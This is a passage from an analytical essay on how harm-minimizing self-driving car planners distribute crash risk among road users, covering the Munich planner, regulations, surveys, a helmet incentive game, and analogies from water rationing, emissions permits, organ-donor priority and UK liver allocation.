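- J<sub>E</sub> is the average difference in risk between pairs of road users, so it favors equal risk.
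- J<sub>M</sub> is the worst harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely, raised to a power that keeps it from swamping the other terms. It is a form of maximin.
- J<sub>R</sub> adds up each person's risk R<sub>i</sub> multiplied by their responsibility r<sub>i</sub>, a number from 0 to just under 1.

These terms can favor different paths. Suppose one path gives one person a 50 percent chance of a harm of 1, the maximum, and leaves a second person safe, while another gives each of them a 50 percent chance of a harm of 0.6. The risks add up to 0.5 on the first path and 0.6 on the second, so J<sub>B</sub> favors the first, but J<sub>E</sub> and J<sub>M</sub> favor the second.

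The responsibility term works as a discount, which is easier to see after combining it with the first term:

$$w_B J_B - \frac{w_B}{n} J_R = \frac{w_B}{n}\sum_{i}(1-r_i)\,R_i$$

If someone's responsibility is 0.4, their risk counts at 60 percent in this part of the cost function. Because responsibility stays below 1, the discount never makes increasing anyone's risk lower the total.

The planner applies a rough form of liability. It works out where each road user could go without breaking traffic rules or the laws of physics, and if a cyclist collides with the car outside that area, it treats the cyclist as responsible. Geisslinger and colleagues accept Kauppinen's point that software is poor at assessing responsibility, and they leave to future work how much less harm to a person should count for each violation. They also assign every motor vehicle a little responsibility based on its mass.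 Harm to a careful driver in a heavy car therefore counts for less because the car is dangerous to others.

### Heavy cars, bare heads and full buses

The planner estimates how badly a crash would hurt someone mainly from how suddenly their speed changes. For two vehicles A and B with masses m, the change in A's speed is

$$\Delta v_A = u \cdot \frac{m_B}{m_A + m_B}$$

Here u is the speed of one vehicle relative to the other, which depends on their speeds and the angle between them. If a 2,000 kg car hits a 1,000 kg car, the heavier car's speed changes by a third of u and the lighter car's by two-thirds, so the planner predicts less harm to the people in the heavier car.

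A planner that considered only the car it hit would therefore always choose the heavier one. But this planner also counts its own car's occupants, and the two cars' changes in speed always add up to their relative speed. Hitting a heavier car spares the people in it partly by shifting harm to the people in the self-driving car. The following table assumes a 1,500 kg self-driving car and a relative speed of 15 meters per second.

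| Car it hits | Change in that car's speed | Change in the self-driving car's speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 kg | 9.0 m/s | 6.0 m/s |
| 2,000 kg | 6.4 m/s | 8.6 m/s |

At moderate speeds, estimated harm rises more steeply as the change in speed grows, so total harm is lowest when the two cars share the change most evenly. Here that means hitting the 2,000 kg car, if the impacts are otherwise alike. The equality and worst-harm terms favor the same choice. If the self-driving car weighed less than about 1,400 kg, all three terms would favor hitting the lighter car instead. Most electric cars weigh more than that, so the planner would usually send them into the heavier car.

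The driver of the heavier car has a weaker complaint than the helmeted rider. A helmet protects its wearer without hurting anyone else, but a car's extra mass protects its occupants by shifting more of the change in speed to whoever they collide with. The formula makes the heavier car the better target because of this same effect.

The planner divides road users into protected ones, such as people in cars and trucks, and unprotected ones, such as pedestrians and cyclists. It does not consider helmets, so it treats two motorcyclists of the same mass and speed alike even if only one wears a helmet. This resembles the proposal to estimate both riders' risks as if both wore helmets, and buying a helmet would not count against a rider.

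The reason is partly practical. Geisslinger notes that a car has no data on another vehicle's safety equipment or number of occupants. This planner therefore doesn't target Goodall's car for its better crash-test rating, but it also counts a full bus as one road user, even the one carrying 31 people in Berkey's Cliffside Road case. If cameras could recognize helmets reliably, an engineer could add a term for them to the harm formula, and the total-risk term would then favor hitting the rider who wore one.

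### Who bore the harm in simulation

Geisslinger and colleagues tested the planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios from CommonRoad, a public collection of recorded and handcrafted traffic situations. They compared it with a "selfish" planner, which minimizes only the risk to its own car, and a standard planner, which ignores risk. The other road users followed fixed paths and never reacted to the car. Because responsibility depends on how people react, the researchers left the responsibility term out, so the results provide no evidence about shifting risk to people at fault.

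With equal weights on the other three terms, the ethical planner lowered the highest risks to pedestrians and cyclists, while the risk to the car itself stayed close to its level under the selfish planner. Geisslinger later repeated the test with weights from a survey and added up the estimated harm in all simulated accidents. The table's figures for other vehicles are the harm to outsiders minus the harm to pedestrians and cyclists.

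| Planner | Self-driving car | Other vehicles | Pedestrians and cyclists | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical (weighted mixture) | 9.48 | 4.23 | 1.50 | 15.21 |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 3.16 | 3.41 | 15.54 |
| Standard | 12.30 | 8.63 | 7.75 | 28.68 |
| Total risk only | 9.32 | 4.00 | 1.58 | 14.90 |
| Equality only | 14.74 | 4.61 | 0.89 | 20.24 |
| Worst harm only | 16.26 | 6.55 | 5.10 | 27.91 |

Compared with the selfish planner, the ethical one cut harm to pedestrians and cyclists by more than half. Harm to the self-driving car rose by 0.51, and harm to other vehicles rose by 1.07. Most of the added burden therefore fell on people who were protected by their cars but had not chosen to ride in a self-driving one, although Geisslinger describes the change as a shift of harm from pedestrians and cyclists to the self-driving car. The simulations produced few accidents, so the exact split may be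 due to chance, but it is a reason to report harm to other drivers separately.

Minimizing total risk protected pedestrians and cyclists almost as well as the mixture did, and it produced the lowest total harm. The same impact hurts unprotected people more, so a planner that adds up harm already gives heavy weight to avoiding them. Used alone, the equality term protected them best, but total harm was more than a third higher than under the total-risk planner. The worst-harm term did little better than ignoring risk, since it may lead a car to accept a likely crash to avoid an unlikely one that would be slightly worse.

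All of this happened in simulation. The Technical University of Munich (TUM, 2023) announced plans to test the software on the road with a research vehicle called EDGAR.

### Counting risk from other people's point of view

A self-driving car that overtakes through another driver's blind spot and pulls in ahead may have exact positions for both vehicles, while the other driver doesn't. The maneuver can then alarm that driver even if it looks safe from inside the car. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) argue in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* that the Munich planner estimates risk only from the car's own perspective, and that it ignores differences both in what road users know and in how badly a crash would hurt them. They are right that it ignores differences in knowledge, but its harm formula does distinguish between heavy and light vehicles and between protected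 and unprotected people.

The researchers' own planner estimates how well others can predict the car's movements. In 683 simulated scenarios, they compared a car that minimized its own risk with one that minimized the average of its own risk and everyone else's. The second car's own risk was 7.5 to 8.7 percent higher, while the risk to each of the other road users was 8.4 to 22.3 percent lower. A car that considered only other people's risk did worst overall, because it put itself in much more danger without consistently making others much safer. Minimizing the average seems easy to defend as a way of asking the protected party to carry more risk, because the increase is small and falls on the car that runs the software.

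The planner can also shift a burden onto attentive drivers. In one scenario, the car had to merge into a line of traffic. When the researchers assumed the other drivers could predict its movements well, it accelerated into a narrow gap between the first two vehicles. When they assumed the drivers were less certain of what it would do, it slowed down and merged into a larger gap behind the second. The researchers set these levels of certainty by hand. A real car that inferred them by watching drivers might squeeze in ahead of someone who was paying attention and leave more room for someone looking at a phone. This is safer than the reverse, but it leaves the cooperative driver with less space.

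Newer planners may make such patterns harder to find. In *Learning to Drive Ethically*, Li and Okhrin (2025) trained EthicAR by trial and error on recordings of real traffic. They trained it to drive well while keeping accumulated risk within a limit, using the Munich measure of probability and harm. The training repeated rare dangerous situations more often than they occur. They report that EthicAR reduced risk more than the methods they compared it with. But a limit on accumulated risk doesn't specify who should bear that risk. An inspector can read the weights in the Munich cost function, but would have to work out from EthicAR's behavior how it treats a heavy car or a careful cyclist.

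### What the rules allow

In a 2017 report, Germany's ethics commission on automated driving opposed any distinction between potential victims by personal features such as age, sex, or physical or mental constitution. It accepted general programming to reduce the number of injuries. It also held that people who help create the risks of mobility must not sacrifice those who are not involved.

The rule on constitution protects the robust 20-year-old, since it forbids software to steer toward someone because their body can withstand the impact. It less clearly protects the helmeted rider, because a helmet is equipment, not part of their constitution. The rule on uninvolved people would help that rider only in the version where they have already stopped on the shoulder.

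An expert group advising the European Commission took a different approach in 2020. According to Geisslinger and colleagues, it treated crash dilemmas as extreme cases of ordinary risk management and wanted vehicles to give pedestrians and cyclists about as much protection as other road users. This means deliberately shifting risk from unprotected people to protected ones. The approach is compatible with the German rule, because being on foot is not a personal feature in the way that age is. Under the two documents together, software may shift risk onto people because they are inside a car, but not because they are young and strong.

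The law is less detailed. *Enter Technico* (Hölzer, 2025) summarizes the German Act on Autonomous Driving of 2021, which requires the accident-avoidance system to aim to avoid and reduce harm. If some harm is unavoidable, the system must give human life the highest priority. If every option endangers human life, it must not weigh people by personal characteristics. A manufacturer could argue that the requirement to reduce harm favors hitting the helmeted rider, and the rider's lawyer could reply that the rule on personal characteristics forbids it.

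A United Nations regulation on automated lane-keeping systems, which also binds manufacturers in the European Union, gives a clearer answer. It lets a car swerve in an emergency only under three conditions:

- Swerving is at least as safe as braking for the occupants and for other road users.
- It doesn't cause a collision with anyone in the car's predicted path.
- It doesn't force a vehicle in the next lane to brake unmanageably hard.

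The second condition largely settles the motorcyclist case for these systems. The car may not swerve into the rider in the next lane to avoid the one ahead, regardless of which of them is wearing a helmet, so the harm falls on whoever is in front.

### The case for braking and its cost

Hölzer, who works on the ethics of automated driving at Mercedes-Benz but wrote the article as a doctoral candidate, thinks all self-driving cars should brake by default. A car that swerves has to predict how other traffic will react, including people it hasn't detected. If it leaves the road, it may lose grip, roll over or hit an obstacle. Braking adds less uncertainty. It also avoids putting law-abiding people in danger to save those who caused the emergency by breaking the law.

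Andrew Chatham, an engineer on the Google project that became Waymo, told the *Guardian* in 2016 that the answer to crash dilemmas was almost always to brake hard. He also said that facing one would usually mean "you made a mistake a couple of seconds earlier" (quoted in Lundgren, 2020, *Safety requirements vs. crashing ethically*). The same year, a Mercedes-Benz manager told *Car and Driver* that the company's cars would save their own occupants first. The company then said that neither programmers nor cars may weigh the value of human lives. These are remarks to journalists, made long before robotaxis were common, so they are weak evidence of what current vehicles do.

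Lundgren doubts that every accident is a mistake to avoid. Roundabouts normally have more crashes than intersections, but the crashes are less serious, so designing roads to prevent deaths may mean accepting more minor collisions.

Braking alone can also cause more harm than necessary. In *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles*, Arab, Khaleghi and Aslansefat (2026) ran 1,880 simulated emergencies at a T-junction with different speeds, warning times and road surfaces. Steering strategies avoided 81 percent of collisions and lowered the average impact speed to 9.0 km/h, compared with 18.9 km/h for emergency braking alone. At the lower speed, a car has less than a quarter of the kinetic energy.

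This is a good argument against a strict brake-only rule, but it doesn't justify choosing whom to hit, because a car can swerve into empty space. The United Nations conditions already allow for this distinction, and a manufacturer that followed them could get much of the benefit of steering without comparing two riders.

### What people approve of

People approve of minimizing harm more readily as a general aim than when they can see who will be harmed. In the Robohub poll, where only 2 percent wanted the car to hit the helmeted rider, 52 percent said cars should minimize overall harm to pedestrians and passengers by "spreading out harms". That wording combines minimizing harm with spreading it out, and these aims can conflict. The respondents were also self-selected, since Robohub's *Reader poll* (2014) was an open invitation, and it began by describing Lin's article.

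The poll also asked about an SUV and a compact car, and this time 20 percent wanted the self-driving car to hit the better-protected SUV and only 3 percent the compact. Robohub's analysts suggested that the helmeted rider is morally and legally in a better position than the bareheaded one, whereas neither driver has done anything wrong. Another possible reason is that an SUV endangers other people and a helmet doesn't. Either way, many respondents seem to have cared about why someone was protected as well as how well.

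Self-interest also affects the answers. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2016) reports a series of online surveys in the United States. In one, 76 percent of 182 respondents thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In another, respondents' median stated likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 59 out of 100 if the government did not require such sacrifices and 21 if it did. The passenger is usually better protected than a pedestrian, so respondents approved of burdening the more resilient party but were less willing to buy a car when they would be that party.

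Geisslinger tried to remove self-interest by asking people to judge risks to two strangers. In one question, the first option gave one person an 80 percent chance of a harm of 0.6 and left the other safe. The second gave one person a 70 percent chance of a harm of 0.4 and the other a 20 percent chance of the greatest harm, 1. The total risk is 0.48 in both, so the choice depends on whether someone cares more about equal risk or about avoiding the worst outcome. From nine such questions, Geisslinger calculated how much weight each person gave to total risk, the worst harm and equality. On average, total risk received 53.5 percent of the weight, the worst harm 34.7 percent and equality 11.7 percent.

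The low weight participants gave equality counts against the coin toss, but the 247 people in the analysis were mostly young men, most were German, and their answers varied widely. More importantly, participants were never told why one stranger faced more risk than the other. Someone who gives equality little weight when choosing between anonymous strangers might still refuse to penalize a rider for wearing a helmet.

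### Fault and the option of equal treatment

Surveys that cover people's conduct give mixed results. In the Robohub poll, 70 percent of respondents said it was unacceptable for a car to always hit people who were breaking traffic laws instead of people who were obeying them, and 20 percent said it was acceptable.

The Moral Machine experiment, an online game run by Edmond Awad and colleagues, seems to contradict this. It collected 40 million decisions about whom a self-driving car should spare, from players in 233 countries and territories. Players spared pedestrians crossing legally about 35 percentage points more often than those crossing illegally. But they had to choose which group to spare, and had no option to say that the car should ignore whether pedestrians were crossing legally.

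Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray (2020) let participants choose equal treatment in a much smaller study, with fewer than 1,000 people. As Hölzer reports, support for saving people of high social status fell from 79.7 percent to 12.7 percent once participants had that option. For age, 61.1 percent preferred equal treatment. But 53.1 percent still wanted to spare those who obeyed the rules. This is the best survey evidence that people want to protect cooperative parties, rather than favoring them only because they have to choose someone.

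The legal scholar Lando Kirchmair and the philosopher Norbert Paulo cite the same study as showing that 81.6 percent preferred to save more lives even when they could choose equal treatment. Hölzer checked the supplementary data and thinks they reversed the figures, and that 81.6 percent chose equal treatment while only 17.9 percent wanted to save more lives. Even if Hölzer is right, the result is hard to interpret because "equal treatment" may not mean the same thing to every participant. Someone who counts every life equally has a reason to save the larger group.

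Seventy percent of Robohub's respondents rejected a rule against lawbreakers, but 53.1 percent of Bigman and Gray's participants favored the law-abiding. The difference may come from the samples, the questions, or both. Robohub asked whether a car should always hit the lawbreaker, which sounds like a punishment, while Bigman and Gray asked whom to spare. Kauppinen's view that reckless people are liable to the harm without deserving it relies on the same distinction between punishing someone and choosing whom to spare.

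### From answers to a rule

Even a large, representative survey would leave a programmer with several problems. One is that most surveys describe outcomes that are certain, such as one person dying or five, whereas a car's software has to act on probabilities. Lundgren points out that one can't simply convert preferences about certain outcomes into preferences about risks, because doing so assumes the independence axiom of expected utility theory. The axiom roughly holds that a preference between two outcomes should stay the same when each is combined with the same third outcome at the same odds, and people often violate it in experiments. Someone who would save five people instead of one might still refuse to expose one person to a high risk to lower five people's risks slightly.

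The survey may also give participants facts that the car doesn't have, such as that one pedestrian is a doctor or that a rider obeyed the law, and participants accept them as true. According to Hölzer, writing in December 2025, current systems can't reliably detect age, sex or social status, and can't always count the people in front of them. They can also treat people unequally without any rule that favors one group. Children, for instance, are smaller and harder for sensors to detect. Engineers can reduce such effects but may not be able to remove them, so a regulator has to decide how much unequal protection to tolerate, even in software that never compares potential victims.

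Real emergencies also offer more than two options. Lundgren notes that the Moral Machine's 26 million possible scenarios are too few and too simple to train a car for real traffic. A programmer who knows that people prefer to spare law-abiding pedestrians still doesn't know how much extra risk to impose on someone who crossed two seconds late, or what the car should do if it calculates only a 60 percent chance that the light was red. To build that preference into the Munich planner, someone would have to set a value of r for each violation, a step that Geisslinger and colleagues left open.

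Finally, a majority can be wrong. Lundgren argues that if most people preferred a racist rule, that would give a programmer no reason to adopt it. Likewise, the 2 percent result in the helmet poll doesn't prove that hitting the helmeted rider is unfair. It does suggest that a manufacturer who programmed a car to hit that rider would have to defend the choice to a public that largely opposed it, including motorcyclists deciding whether to wear a helmet.

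## Whether people protect themselves less when protection attracts burdens

If cars steer toward riders who wear helmets, riders may stop wearing them, as Lin feared. In *Autonomes Fahren*, he wrote that sales of cars known for safety, such as Volvos, might fall for the same reason. The motorcyclist who wrote the Zócalo Public Square essay considered giving up the helmet for this reason. If enough riders did so, a rule meant to minimize deaths would increase them.

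### The helmet game

A simple game shows how this could happen. It uses the same invented risks as the original case, so it is an illustration, not a forecast. Two riders each decide whether to wear a helmet, and then a car has to hit one of them. If they make the same choice, the car picks at random. The table gives one rider's risk of death.

| Rule | This rider's choice | Other rider wears a helmet | Other rider is bareheaded |
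|---|---|---|---|
| Minimize deaths | Helmet | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Minimize deaths | No helmet | 0 | 0.25 |
| Toss a coin | Helmet | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Toss a coin | No helmet | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Under the minimizing rule, each rider is safer without a helmet whatever the other does, so neither wears one and the crash causes 0.5 expected deaths. If both had worn helmets, it would have caused 0.3. Harm minimization therefore creates a prisoner's dilemma between the riders, although Gogoll and Müller proposed it as the solution to one among car owners.

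Under the coin toss, a helmet helps its wearer in either case, so both riders wear one and expected deaths are 0.3. When one rider had a helmet and the other didn't, minimizing harm led to 0.1 fewer expected deaths than the coin toss, but once both riders choose what to wear, it leads to 0.2 more.

### Adding ordinary crashes

The game leaves out most of the reasons to wear a helmet. Riders also skid on wet roads and collide with cars that had no choice to make, and in those crashes a helmet always helps. Suppose it lowers the risk of death from 0.5 to 0.3 there too. Let a be the rate at which a rider gets into forced choices and b the rate of ordinary crashes. Going bareheaded costs the rider 0.20b in ordinary crashes. In forced choices it gains 0.15a if the other rider wears a helmet and 0.05a if not. Dropping the helmet therefore pays only if

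$$a > \frac{0.20}{0.15}\,b \approx 1.33\,b \quad \text{(other rider helmeted)}$$

$$a > \frac{0.20}{0.05}\,b = 4\,b \quad \text{(other rider bareheaded)}$$

The incentive to ride without a helmet weakens as more riders do so. If forced choices were twice as common as ordinary crashes, a rider would benefit from going without a helmet while most others wore one, but not once most had stopped. Helmet use would therefore settle at about half of riders.

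Real forced choices are surely much rarer than ordinary crashes, and Lin allows that they may be rare. If there were one for every thousand ordinary crashes, the minimizing rule would cancel less than 0.1% of a helmet's benefit. A rider would have to overestimate the danger of being targeted more than a thousandfold for riding without a helmet to seem safer. News stories about cars that aim at helmets might lead a few people to overestimate it that much. Lin's logic is sound, but the effect he predicts is probably negligible. The same goes for Volvos, since they protect their owners in every kind of crash.

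The effect could be large where the rule applies nearly every time the protection is useful. For instance, people buy backup generators mainly for power cuts, so an operator who always cut off generator owners first would remove much of the reason to buy one. The effect should also be larger when people know the rule in advance and have enough at stake to work out whether the protection is still worthwhile.

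### Water rationing

The simplest way to ration water in a drought is to make everyone cut their past use by the same percentage, but this penalizes people who have already saved water. Suppose two towns each used 150 gallons per person a day until one replaced its old toilets and lawns and reduced its use to 90. A 25 percent cut leaves the thrifty town with 67.5 gallons and the other with 112.5, which is more than the thrifty town was using when the drought began.

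California needed a 25 percent cut in urban water use in 2015. Regulators gave each supplier a target between 4 and 36 percent, with larger cuts where residents used more, according to the California State Water Board's *Extending the Emergency Water Conservation Regulation* (2016). Under those tiers, the thrifty town would cut 16 percent and the other 28 percent, leaving them with 75.6 and 108 gallons. The gap is smaller, but the thrifty town would still have more water if it had never saved.

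Suppliers also measured their cuts against 2013, so water a town began saving in 2014 counted toward its target, but water it had been saving since 2005 did not. The Associated Press (2015) reported that regulators based the targets on use in the summer of 2014 to reward communities that had cut back since the drought began. Many commenters wanted the plan to account for past conservation, climate, lot size or income, but the California State Water Board (2015) kept the tiers as the best way to reach a 25 percent cut. The credits it added in 2016 were for hot climates, growth and new drought-resilient supplies dating from after the start of 2013. The Metropolitan Water District of Southern California, a wholesaler, proposed a shortage formula that does give its member agencies credit for past conservation.

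Cutting everyone's water by the same percentage doesn't minimize harm, because a town that has already removed its lawns has little left to give up painlessly. A regulator who wanted the least harm would take more from a town that still waters its lawns, as California partly did. Rationing is therefore evidence about what people do when saving water attracts a burden, whatever the reason for the rule.

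That evidence gives little sign that the prospect of added burdens deters people from protecting themselves. The Alliance for Water Efficiency's *An Assessment of Increasing Water-Use Efficiency on Demand Hardening* (2015) examined shortages from 1970 to 2013 at seven suppliers in the American Southwest and surveyed households by telephone. "Demand hardening" means that customers who already use water efficiently find it harder to cut back further. Higher use per person before a shortage did not lead to larger savings during it, and customers' response depended largely on how vigorously suppliers enforced the restrictions. Suppliers had worried about demand hardening for years but kept investing in efficiency.

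The surveys suggest that one reason was that households cared a great deal about low water bills. An efficient toilet lowers the bill every month, while rationing comes only in occasional droughts. In the helmet model, this means b is much larger than a. But the study is weak evidence about incentives. It didn't compare similar places with different rationing rules, all seven suppliers had invested heavily in efficiency, and several of them helped pay for the research. Customers might have saved even more water if they had expected credit for it.

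### Permits based on past pollution

Companies have more reason than households to work out how a future rule will treat them. In a cap-and-trade program, a regulator limits total emissions and issues permits that firms can trade. Regulators have often given firms free permits in proportion to their past emissions, a practice called grandfathering. A firm that cut its emissions early then gets fewer permits than a rival that didn't. West Coast Environmental Law, a Canadian organization, described a proposal called baseline protection, which is meant to keep this prospect from discouraging early cuts.

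Grandfathering can be defended in a similar way to the harm-minimizing car. In *What is grandfathering?*, Knight says its most promising justification is that an extra permit increases welfare more when it goes to a high emitter than to a low one. If so, withholding permits from the cleaner firm does less harm, and the burden falls on the firm that took care.

*Grandfathering with Anticipation* (Costello and Grainger, 2022) models what firms do when they expect such a rule. Suppose a permit will be worth $20 and each extra ton emitted now will bring the firm 0.8 of a permit later. Ignoring the delay, the extra ton is worth $16 in permits, so the firm will emit it even at a loss of up to $16. Firms then pollute more than they would if they expected no regulation. In a simulation of 4,898 fishing firms on the high seas, fewer fish remained when firms expected grandfathered fishing rights than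 when there was no regulation.

*The benefits of flipping environmental market rules* (University of Wisconsin–Madison, 2023) describes their alternative, "reverse-grandfathering", in which every firm starts with the same number of permits and loses some according to its past emissions. In the example above, the firm would now lose 0.8 of a permit for each extra ton, which works like a $16 tax. Large emitters might block the change politically. The fishing market was hypothetical, and in 2023 Grainger still aimed to measure how much firms actually anticipate such rules.

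Other researchers have found responses to similar rules. According to the Cato Institute, when regulators of the American surf clam fishery decided to give rights to active vessels, boats returned to the fishery and increased the pressure on the clams. In Europe's carbon market, cement plants had to produce a minimum amount to keep their full free permits. Branger, Ponssard and colleagues (2015), in *EU ETS, free allocations and activity level thresholds*, used data on 246 plants that make clinker, the main ingredient of cement, to estimate that the thresholds led plants to produce an extra 6.4 million tonnes in 2012, or 5 percent of the EU's output. That figure depends on an estimate of what plants would otherwise have produced in a year of weak demand, and the rule rewarded output, not pollution as such. It still shows that firms will make something they don't need to qualify for a better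 allocation.

The effect seems to have been especially strong where firms earned credits for destroying waste gases. HFC-23 is a potent greenhouse gas that forms during the production of a refrigerant. *Perverse incentives under the CDM* reports that plants in a United Nations credit program produced significantly less of it when they couldn't claim credits. Schneider and Kollmuss (2015), in *Perverse effects of carbon markets on HFC-23 and SF6 abatement projects*, studied Russian plants under a related program and found dramatic increases in waste gas after crediting began in 2008, according to Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases*. Each tonne destroyed earned thousands of credits, which could be worth more than the cost of destroying it. These plants had little other reason to keep their waste low, like riders who have almost no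 ordinary crashes.

Anticipation doesn't always change behavior, even when a lot of money is involved. A 2014 California law requires local agencies to stop the depletion of groundwater by about 2040. *Anticipatory Effects of Regulating the Commons* (Bruno and Hagerty, 2025) compares farmland on either side of boundaries between areas with stricter and looser future limits. It finds no difference in new orchards and vineyards, new wells or estimated water use. Either farmers expect weak enforcement or the limits are too far off to matter to them. This suggests that a burden decades away may have little effect on behavior now. The study doesn't directly test Costello and Grainger's race, because it compares stricter limits with looser ones, not different ways of dividing up the water.

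Regulators can also avoid the problem by ignoring each firm's past emissions. ICAP, an international forum on emissions trading, describes benchmarks that give every firm in an industry the same number of permits per unit of output, so a cleaner firm keeps the benefit of being clean. The proposal to have a car estimate both riders' risks as if both wore helmets works the same way, because neither rider can change the car's choice by taking a helmet off.

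### Priority for registered organ donors

Israel has tried rewarding cooperation directly. A 2008 law gives people priority for a transplant if they registered as donors at least three years before joining the waiting list. People who have donated an organ, or whose close relative became a donor at death, get higher priority. *Attitudes, knowledge, and preferences of the Israeli public* lists 3.5 extra points for them, 2 for registered donors and 1 for close relatives of registered donors. *Israel’s 2008 Organ Transplant Law* describes the points as a tie-breaker between patients with similar medical need.

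Stoler, Kessler and colleagues (2016), in *Incentivizing Authorization for Deceased Organ Donation With Organ Allocation Priority*, examined 2,244 donation requests made to the families of brain-dead adults in Israel from 1998 to 2015. Families there make the final decision, and a law gives them priority for transplants if they agree. Consent rose from 45.0 percent before the government publicized the law in late 2010 to 55.1 percent afterwards. Most of the rise came from families of people who had not registered as donors. Consent among these families rose from 42.2 to 51.1 percent.

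| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Families who consented, 1998–2010 and 2011–2015 | 45.0% | 55.1% |
| Registered donors among potential donors, same periods | 5.7% | 11.2% |
| Actual donors per million people, 2006–2010 and 2011–2015 | 9.0 | 9.2 |

The incentive may not explain the whole increase in consent. Large publicity campaigns began at the same time, and hospital coordinators started mentioning priority when they asked for consent, so the study can't separate the effect of the incentive from the effect of being reminded about donation. It also had no comparison country. Consent had already reached 53.2 percent in 2009, before the campaigns. When Stoler and colleagues adjusted for a steady yearly trend, the odds of consent were still 1.37 times as high after 2010, but the confidence interval ran from 1.01 to 1.87, so the true effect could be very small.

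The number of donors per million people barely changed. Stoler and colleagues attribute this partly to outside factors, such as fewer deaths in traffic accidents, and think the number would probably have fallen without the law. *Challenges and Opportunities in the Supply of Living Kidney Donation* notes that more people registered before a deadline for gaining priority sooner, and that registrations fell afterward.

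People can also get the reward without cooperating. Consent among families of registered donors fell from 91.3 to 87.0 percent. The drop may be due to chance, but Stoler and colleagues suggest that some people may have registered to get the priority and told their families to refuse.

Few healthy people expect to need a transplant, but registering as a donor takes almost no effort, so even a small chance of benefiting can justify it. A rider who takes off a helmet loses its protection in every ordinary crash, so a response to this law is weak evidence that riders would stop wearing helmets. The priority rule also affects many patients once they need an organ, and about 30 percent of transplant recipients in 2014 got their organs because of it.

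### The long-run reply

A defender of harm minimization can accept all this. If steering toward helmeted riders makes riders stop wearing helmets and more people die, a consistent minimizer would reject the rule because it doesn't minimize harm. Someone applying Harsanyi's rule utilitarianism would already count the rule's effects on what riders wear. Costello and Grainger similarly argue that an assessment of a permit market should count what firms do before it opens.

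This reply requires the programmer to commit to a rule in advance. By the time the car has to choose, each helmet is already on or off, and hitting the helmeted rider still means fewer expected deaths. The car must accept the worse result in that crash so that riders can expect that wearing a helmet won't count against them. California's regulators faced a similar choice in 2015, when the drought had already come. They kept the tiers that would best deliver a 25 percent cut, even though full credit for older savings might have encouraged towns to save before the next drought.

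Riders can't respond to a rule they don't know about, but a fleet's crash record would eventually reveal its rule. A rider killed under a secret rule would also have at least as strong a complaint as one killed under a public rule. Regulators have tried to prevent a similar response from firms by basing permits on years before anyone expected a market. Costello and Grainger doubt that this still works, because firms have learned to expect such markets.

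The programmer also has to predict how many riders would respond. Suppose again that a rider gets into one forced choice for every thousand ordinary crashes. A million ordinary crashes come with 500 forced choices, because each of those involves two riders. Even if every forced choice pairs a helmeted rider with a bareheaded one, minimizing saves only 50 more lives than the coin toss. Each additional bareheaded rider in an ordinary crash adds 0.2 deaths on average. The rule therefore causes more deaths than it prevents if it adds more than 250 bareheaded riders to the million crashes, or one in 4,000.

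The effect on helmet use is probably too small for a survey to detect, but the benefit of minimizing is probably negligible too. To tell which is larger, a minimizer would need to know how many riders are already close to giving up their helmets, how many have heard of the rule, and whether they believe it.

The same arithmetic could support a much harsher rule of always hitting the rider without a helmet. In those 500 forced choices, this rule would kill 50 more people than the coin toss, but it would save more lives overall if it led more than one rider in 4,000 to start wearing a helmet. An AI that minimizes long-run harm would then have to adopt it, although it puts the whole risk on someone who did nothing to cause the emergency.

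The long-run reply also applies only to people who could respond by giving up their protection. A robust 20-year-old can't become frail to avoid being hit, so even a minimizer that counts every future change in behavior has no such reason to spare them.

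## Liver allocation and triage when resilience is not chosen

Younger patients with liver failure are often expected to survive longer without a transplant than older patients whose blood tests are equally bad. Like the robust 20-year-old in a crash, they did nothing to earn this advantage, and in the UK it puts them further down the queue for a liver.

Since March 2018, the UK has ranked most adults on its national list by a Transplant Benefit Score. When a liver becomes available, a computer predicts how long each patient would live with that liver and how long they would live without a transplant, counting only the next five years. The score is the difference in days:

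$$\text{score} = \text{predicted survival with the transplant} - \text{predicted survival without one}$$

Attia, Rowe and colleagues (2023) report in *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* that the predictions use 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor. The British Liver Trust, a patient charity, explains that the liver is offered first to the patient with the highest score for it in the country. That patient's doctors then decide whether it is suitable.

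The score applies only to livers donated after brain death, and super-urgent patients and some others are offered those livers first. If a donor died after their heart stopped, known as circulatory death, doctors at the nearest transplant center choose the recipient. In the scheme's first seven and a half years, surgeons transplanted 4,924 livers from brain-death donors and 1,699 from circulatory-death donors, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*. The share of livers allocated by score may shrink, because circulatory-death donors now outnumber brain-death donors across all organs, by 793 to 636 in 2025/26, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Organ Donation and Transplantation Activity Data* (2026).

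### Why the UK chose benefit

The official policy, NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), traces the score to a working group set up in 2013. The group had to find the system with the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from the day a patient joined the list. It considered three aims, which the British Liver Trust calls need, utility and benefit. Need puts the sickest patients first, utility favors those who would live longest after a transplant, and benefit favors those whose lives a transplant would extend the most.

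These can each select a different person. Here are three invented patients who match the same liver:

| Patient | Years of life without a transplant | Years of life with one | Years gained | Aim that selects this patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25 | 3 | 2.75 | Need |
| B | 1 | 9 | 8 | Benefit |
| C | 6 | 12 | 6 | Utility |

Suppose a second liver arrives two years later. If A or B received the first, C is still alive to receive the second, but if C received the first, A and B have both died. Making C, the resilient patient, wait therefore saves a life, and C bears a delay rather than death. This is a better argument for burdening the stronger party than any in the crash case, because the helmeted motorcyclist has no second chance. The argument depends on more livers arriving before C becomes too ill for surgery.

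In *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, Allen, Taylor and colleagues describe how the designers compared the aims. The designers built one statistical model of survival on the list and another of survival after a transplant. They then simulated which patients in a separate group would have received each liver under the first model, the second, or both combined. The combination was the best, judged by deaths on the list and years of life.

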